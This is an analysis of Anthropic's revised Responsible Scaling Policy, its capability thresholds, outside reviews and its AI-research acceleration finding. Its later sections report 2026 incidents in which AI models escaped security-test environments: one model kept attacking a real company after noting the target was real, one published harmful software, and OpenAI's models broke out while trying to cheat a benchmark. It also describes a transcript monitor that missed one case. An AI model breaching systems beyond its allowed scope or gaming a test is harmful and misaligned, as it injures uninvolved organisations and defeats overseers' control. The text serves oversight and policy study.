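The lists differ most for the strongest capabilities. One threshold concerns novel biological or chemical weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to cover the most likely routes to this harm and to advise policymakers on detecting it. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little. Making that argument would probably require security at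 about RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft of the weights by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously presented such security as its own future commitment.

The other three thresholds cover help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons, AI systems trusted so widely that they could commit serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list, as well as cyber operations, which it had previously only kept under assessment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removals.

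A duty to delay survives in an appendix, in two situations that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the automated research threshold. The rules are roughly:

If Anthropic has a highly capable model and no rival is close, it delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

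Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation the rewrite was meant to address. Both also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is unsure about competitors, whereas version 2.0 required it to apply the stronger safeguards when it was unsure about a model's capability. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes these commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as mainly a signal of intentions.

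### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already covered. It always covers models that carry out large-scale research without supervision.

For each threat, staff describe the evidence and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. They also state whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company meets its own recommendations for the industry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the benefits justify the risk. In the notation used earlier, with R as the residual risk, the rule is:

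> Estimate R at least every six months. Proceed if the company judges that the benefits justify R.

Anthropic's rule has no τ, the limit that an organisation sets in advance, so the company can weigh each case afresh. Under the NIST framework, a company can choose a lenient tolerance but should at least document it before comparing the risk with it. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve, and the company must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

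Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments, but it grades its progress publicly and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One early goal was to launch research projects on unusually ambitious security methods. On 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 came out, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, which suggests that the goal was fairly easy to meet. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

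A harder goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters that would at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself.

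Most of the new machinery resembles a management system. The table classifies the main parts of version 3.4.

| Part of the policy | Structure | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for helping novices make weapons | If-then | It keeps ASL-3 protections or better |
| Threshold for automated research | If-then | It carries out a list of safety projects |
| Commitments related to competitors | If-then | It may have to delay, depending on rivals |
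| Industry-wide recommendations | If-then | None that binds it alone |
| Risk Reports | Management system | It assesses its risks and explains its decisions |
| Roadmap | Management system | It sets objectives and reports progress |
| Outside review and staff complaints | Management system | It receives criticism and investigates breaches |

The last three rows have counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on risk assessment, objectives and audit. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in one Risk Report, it must track the change and generally discuss it in the next report. An auditor would recognise this procedure, but the ISO standard would also require the company to have criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable.

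### Outside review in practice

Version 3.4 requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, which may be public or private. Anthropic must then show reviewers everything it can legally share. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They can publish criticism if they keep confidential details secret.

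Anthropic began arranging reviews before it had to. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the first Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

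The review was useful because METR examined whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, but the review gave METR no power over the model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions, but they expected different terms in future.

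### Karnofsky's case against strict triggers

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives his personal reasons. One was the incentives the old policy created. He argues that if Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the policy's higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, because it could not have achieved the required security in time. That would have greatly damaged the company, and he thought the public would have gained little. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

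Karnofsky argues that fixing the response in advance shifts commercial pressure to the measurement of capabilities, because a company that cannot change the response can still dispute whether a capability has reached the threshold.

Karnofsky next describes a "grey zone", the period after a company can no longer show that a risk is low but before it can convince others that the risk is high. This period may be very long. Anthropic had been in it with biological weapons since activating its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one clear line that companies would reach before they imposed serious risks but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. He expects that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm and would encourage its competitors.

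He also thinks a target motivates staff only if they can reach it. Anthropic's teams worked hard on jailbreak resistance because it was difficult but possible. Protecting the weights against the best-resourced states was so far beyond them that they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal record produces a better time than aiming for a world record.

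These arguments do not all support the same remedy. If the old targets were impossible, Anthropic could have replaced them with strict but achievable ones. The grey zone is a reason not to decide in advance when to pause, but it is also what a safety margin is for. Karnofsky answers that a precaution taken by one company alone may not reduce the total risk. That depends on how rivals would behave, which he judges with some confidence but outsiders have few ways to check.

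### Reports without a stopping rule

Critics object that a company can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is severe and still go ahead. Version 3.4 allows this if the company's leaders believe the benefits are large enough. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve. Williams and Freund expect such a report to cause less public reaction than a broken promise to pause would have. They conclude that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

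Part of the objection concerns trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed warnings that the company could not secure itself against states. The commenter regarded the rewrite as a broken promise but agreed that the security goals had been unrealistic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also writes that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new version's main design principle.

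Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to write good reports or set demanding goals. He hopes outsiders will compare the documents and competitors will feel pressure to match the best ones. This could work on companies that care about their reputation for safety, but it gives little protection against one that publishes a perfunctory report and accepts the criticism.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, first reacted negatively but became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought losing that commitment mattered less than it appeared to. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, or to an escape clause that would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. They also valued the policy's attention to internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone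 outside the company uses them.

They still wanted more commitments that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Their verdict depended on what Anthropic did next, and the threshold for automated research was an early test.

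### Moving the AI research threshold

The last versions of Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. A model reached the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

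On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The company had promised a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without declaring the threshold met. This was a sensible use of a safety margin. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and found most of the evidence clearly presented.

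Two weeks after that statement, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. The one remaining threshold would be reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which was Anthropic's previous definition of the higher level. Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case, although Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain similar analysis. The company removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it was struggling to show that its model was below it. This is consistent with both Karnofsky's account of a badly designed trigger and the critics' fear that companies will move thresholds as they approach them.

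Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July. In version 3.1 it made clear that "double the rate" referred to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Double the rate means two such years in one:

> (3 × 3)² = 81

Doubling productivity would be a much lower bar. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much lower. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the effective amount of labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up:

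> 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's model is simple and its inputs are uncertain, but it suggests that a threshold based on doubled productivity would have been reached much earlier.

The July revision excluded a different case from the threshold, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the pace of its fastest extended period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend would lead to further acceleration. The threshold is also met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five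 times the cost.

### Twice the speed, with most of the evidence redacted

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

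METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the work. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

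Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

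The interval extends well to both sides of 2, so even a threshold that looks numerical has a grey zone. Outsiders have less evidence than METR had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could still be read as a single jump followed by normal progress. Including unreleased models weakens that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for this subject, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on the central question.

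In early November, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, in which it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research.

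Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer forced it to pause. The November decision partly supports this prediction, since the company declared a threshold met based only on expectations, while the measurements were still ambiguous. But either METR's estimate, published five days earlier, or the legal risk of misleading investors in a prospectus could have led Anthropic to make the same statement. The August report is evidence against the prediction, because the public version sounded more certain than the private one even though no pause was at stake.

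### What meeting the threshold changed

Version 3.4 lists the safety work that Anthropic must do if the threshold is met. The company must complete significant projects on advanced security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its own search for jailbreaks. It must publish the results in Risk Reports and have at least one outside expert review them. Anthropic was already doing some of this work as Roadmap goals and had finished the jailbreak project a month before.

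None of these duties stops training or internal use, where automated research takes place. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at this threshold are much stricter. They include that a company make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal or misuse its model, and that not even its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must report whether it meets that standard, but it may continue even if it does not.

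The policy's wording also creates a gap. The strictest review and the commitments related to competitors apply to highly capable models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. Its November decision was about expected progress, and it had just said that its newest public model had not crossed it. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but does not yet have a model subject to those duties. That argument is weaker under the appendix, which also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop.

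On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a pause, but since version 3.1 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment obliges it to. The announcement shows that a company without a fixed trigger can still hold models back, which critics of the rewrite had reason to doubt. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can decide when to end it. Pausing public release also does little to slow the acceleration itself if researchers keep using the models internally.

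Anthropic may eventually add a rule about the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's Roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy framework on pace, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised in 2025 connect thresholds to decisions more directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability. Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and the remaining risk, and management decides. For AI research, one sign of Critical is that developing a new generation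 of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is closer to the EU code. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. Reaching a capability level now starts an assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the residual risk is acceptable.

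All three companies signed the EU code, which requires them to hold back a model if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Anthropic's rewrite did not remove that duty, and the code still requires the company to define capability tiers for cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy no longer lists. Williams and Freund note that the company now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Anthropic can therefore revise the voluntary policy without changing those obligations. The separation may also limit state laws that penalise developers for violating their published frameworks, because regulators might only be able to enforce the compliance document.

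## Models that broke out of security tests in 2026

While Anthropic was revising its thresholds, its models were entering other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic did not notice until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents, followed by a fourth in August. Meta confirmed one that month, and Google confirmed three in September.

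OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get past a barrier and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors that left a connection open, and Google's had the same cause. All eight incidents at Meta, Anthropic and Google involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several developers. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also blamed an error by Irregular for incidents involving its own models.

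### The companies' accounts

Anthropic and Google were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions, since the purpose was to measure what the models could do.

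Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran the software in the hour or so it was available, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

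The first search missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Google's incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models stopped as soon as they recognised that they had entered real companies' systems. Irregular said it had notified the developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes a Google vice-president as saying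 that "the model acted appropriately", and adds that it reportedly took no information. That explains why Google was less worried about the model, but the test had still given the model access to three companies that had not agreed to take part.

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

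### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude's behaviour, because it had misinformed the model in its prompts. By September it had changed its view and identified two faults in Claude's behaviour: biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

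The main evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

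In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide its actions or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

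In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company describes its response. It paused cyber evaluations, moved its riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation, and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a human. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the following practices:

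- Isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Check that the exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions to the model.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic resumed the evaluations once these measures were in place.

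### Capability thresholds and a wrongly connected test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks during any of the four incidents. In January the policy still kept cyber operations under assessment, but version 3.0 removed this in February. The frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 included cyberattacks as a formal category, yet their models entered real systems in the same way, so the missing category does not explain what happened at Anthropic.

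A better explanation is that an if-then rule applies only once a company has measured a model's capability, and these models caused harm during the measurement. The safeguards that a threshold normally triggers, such as filters on a released model, would not have helped either, because testers switch them off.

A company could instead set the trigger by the last model it tested, with T as the threshold and b as the safety margin:

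> If the previous model reached T − b, verify containment before testing the next one.

This rule might have caught the open connection if someone had checked the network itself and not just its description. However, Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques in the first three incidents, so even a model well below a threshold for catastrophic cyberattacks could have done the same damage. Checking the connection before every hacking test would be simpler and would also protect against weaker models.

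A capability trigger would have been more useful in OpenAI's case. A sealed test environment that holds one model may not hold a more skilled one, so how secure the environment is should depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at Critical, its higher level. A threshold for stronger test environments would have to be lower than Critical, since a model can break out of a test long before it could cause a catastrophe.

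Capability scores are also a poor guide to whether a model will stop its attack. The internal research model stopped and Mythos 5 did not, although they were roughly equally capable. But when Anthropic reran the internal model's test, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. For this kind of risk, a company needs evidence about a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and the EU code already requires both.

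Anthropic's new practices have an if-then form, since testers must meet certain conditions before they start. Testing a model with reduced safeguards triggers these conditions, whatever the model's score.

### Suppliers, audits and certificates

A management system covers this failure more directly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control outside services relevant to its AI management system, and the standard's Annex A includes a control on suppliers. A testing firm that runs unreleased models is such a supplier if the organisation has included testing in the scope of its system. An auditor could have asked who was responsible for isolating the tests and requested records showing that someone had checked the isolation.

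The answers might have exposed the problem. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. But the standard does not specify how to control a supplier, so an auditor might have accepted a signed questionnaire in which the supplier said the tests were offline.

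Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about a year when the first incident occurred, and Google also had one. Neither certificate prevented the incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's certificate covered tests of unreleased models, or whether its auditor examined Irregular. Google's certificate names services that customers buy, which suggests that its auditor had no reason to examine Irregular. Outsiders also cannot count the accidents that certified procedures may have prevented, so these cases are weak evidence about certification in general.

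Sampling would also have made the intrusions hard to find. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first search led to an intrusion. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of them at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

> 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

This is a good argument for monitoring every run, which software can do, though imperfectly. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

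Anthropic's response closely followed what the ISO standard calls corrective action. It stopped the tests, looked for causes, searched for similar cases, changed its procedures and revised its first diagnosis when new evidence contradicted it. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published an incident of its own. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

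OpenAI's disclosure also shows why incident reports matter beyond the company that writes them. Four developers used the same supplier, but an audit of one would not have warned the others. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents to users of an AI system, but the organisations that these models attacked were not users. The NIST framework is broader because it calls for telling affected communities about incidents.

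### Reporting under the EU code

Signatories to the EU code must send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so if any of them was serious, its report was due by 29 July. It told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Google, which also signed the code, publicly confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the dates of these public statements don't show whether either company met the deadline.

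Companies also have to judge for themselves what counts as serious. Google did not disclose its incidents on the grounds that the model had behaved well, but a breach can be serious however the model behaves afterwards. Among Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5's intrusion is the clearest candidate for a serious incident, because the model's software ran on 15 systems unconnected with the test. Meta did not sign the code, but the AI Act itself requires it to report serious incidents involving any model in the systemic-risk class.

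The AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. The reported requests went only to Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google had confirmed its own incidents about four weeks before Virkkunen spoke.

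Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisations based in the EU. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models attacked, so outsiders cannot answer that question.

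### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope. Stanciuc writes that they objected that the incidents happened during testing, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

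The exemption has a fairly strong basis in the text. Anthropic ran these evaluations before release and described one of the models as an internal research model, which customers could not use. If that model never went on the market, it would be the hardest for the Commission to regulate.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Anthropic's models did act on real systems, but the exclusion seems meant for planned trials, so this argument is weaker than the one from Article 55.

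The code tells companies to bring out a model's full ability in tests and, in many cases, to let independent outsiders test it. Both practices make tests more informative, but they also put models with fewer safeguards into environments the developer does not run. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could penalise a company for testing a released model too little, but might be unable to use the AI Act against one that tested it dangerously. Other EU laws would still apply, since the Act requires exempt research to comply with them.
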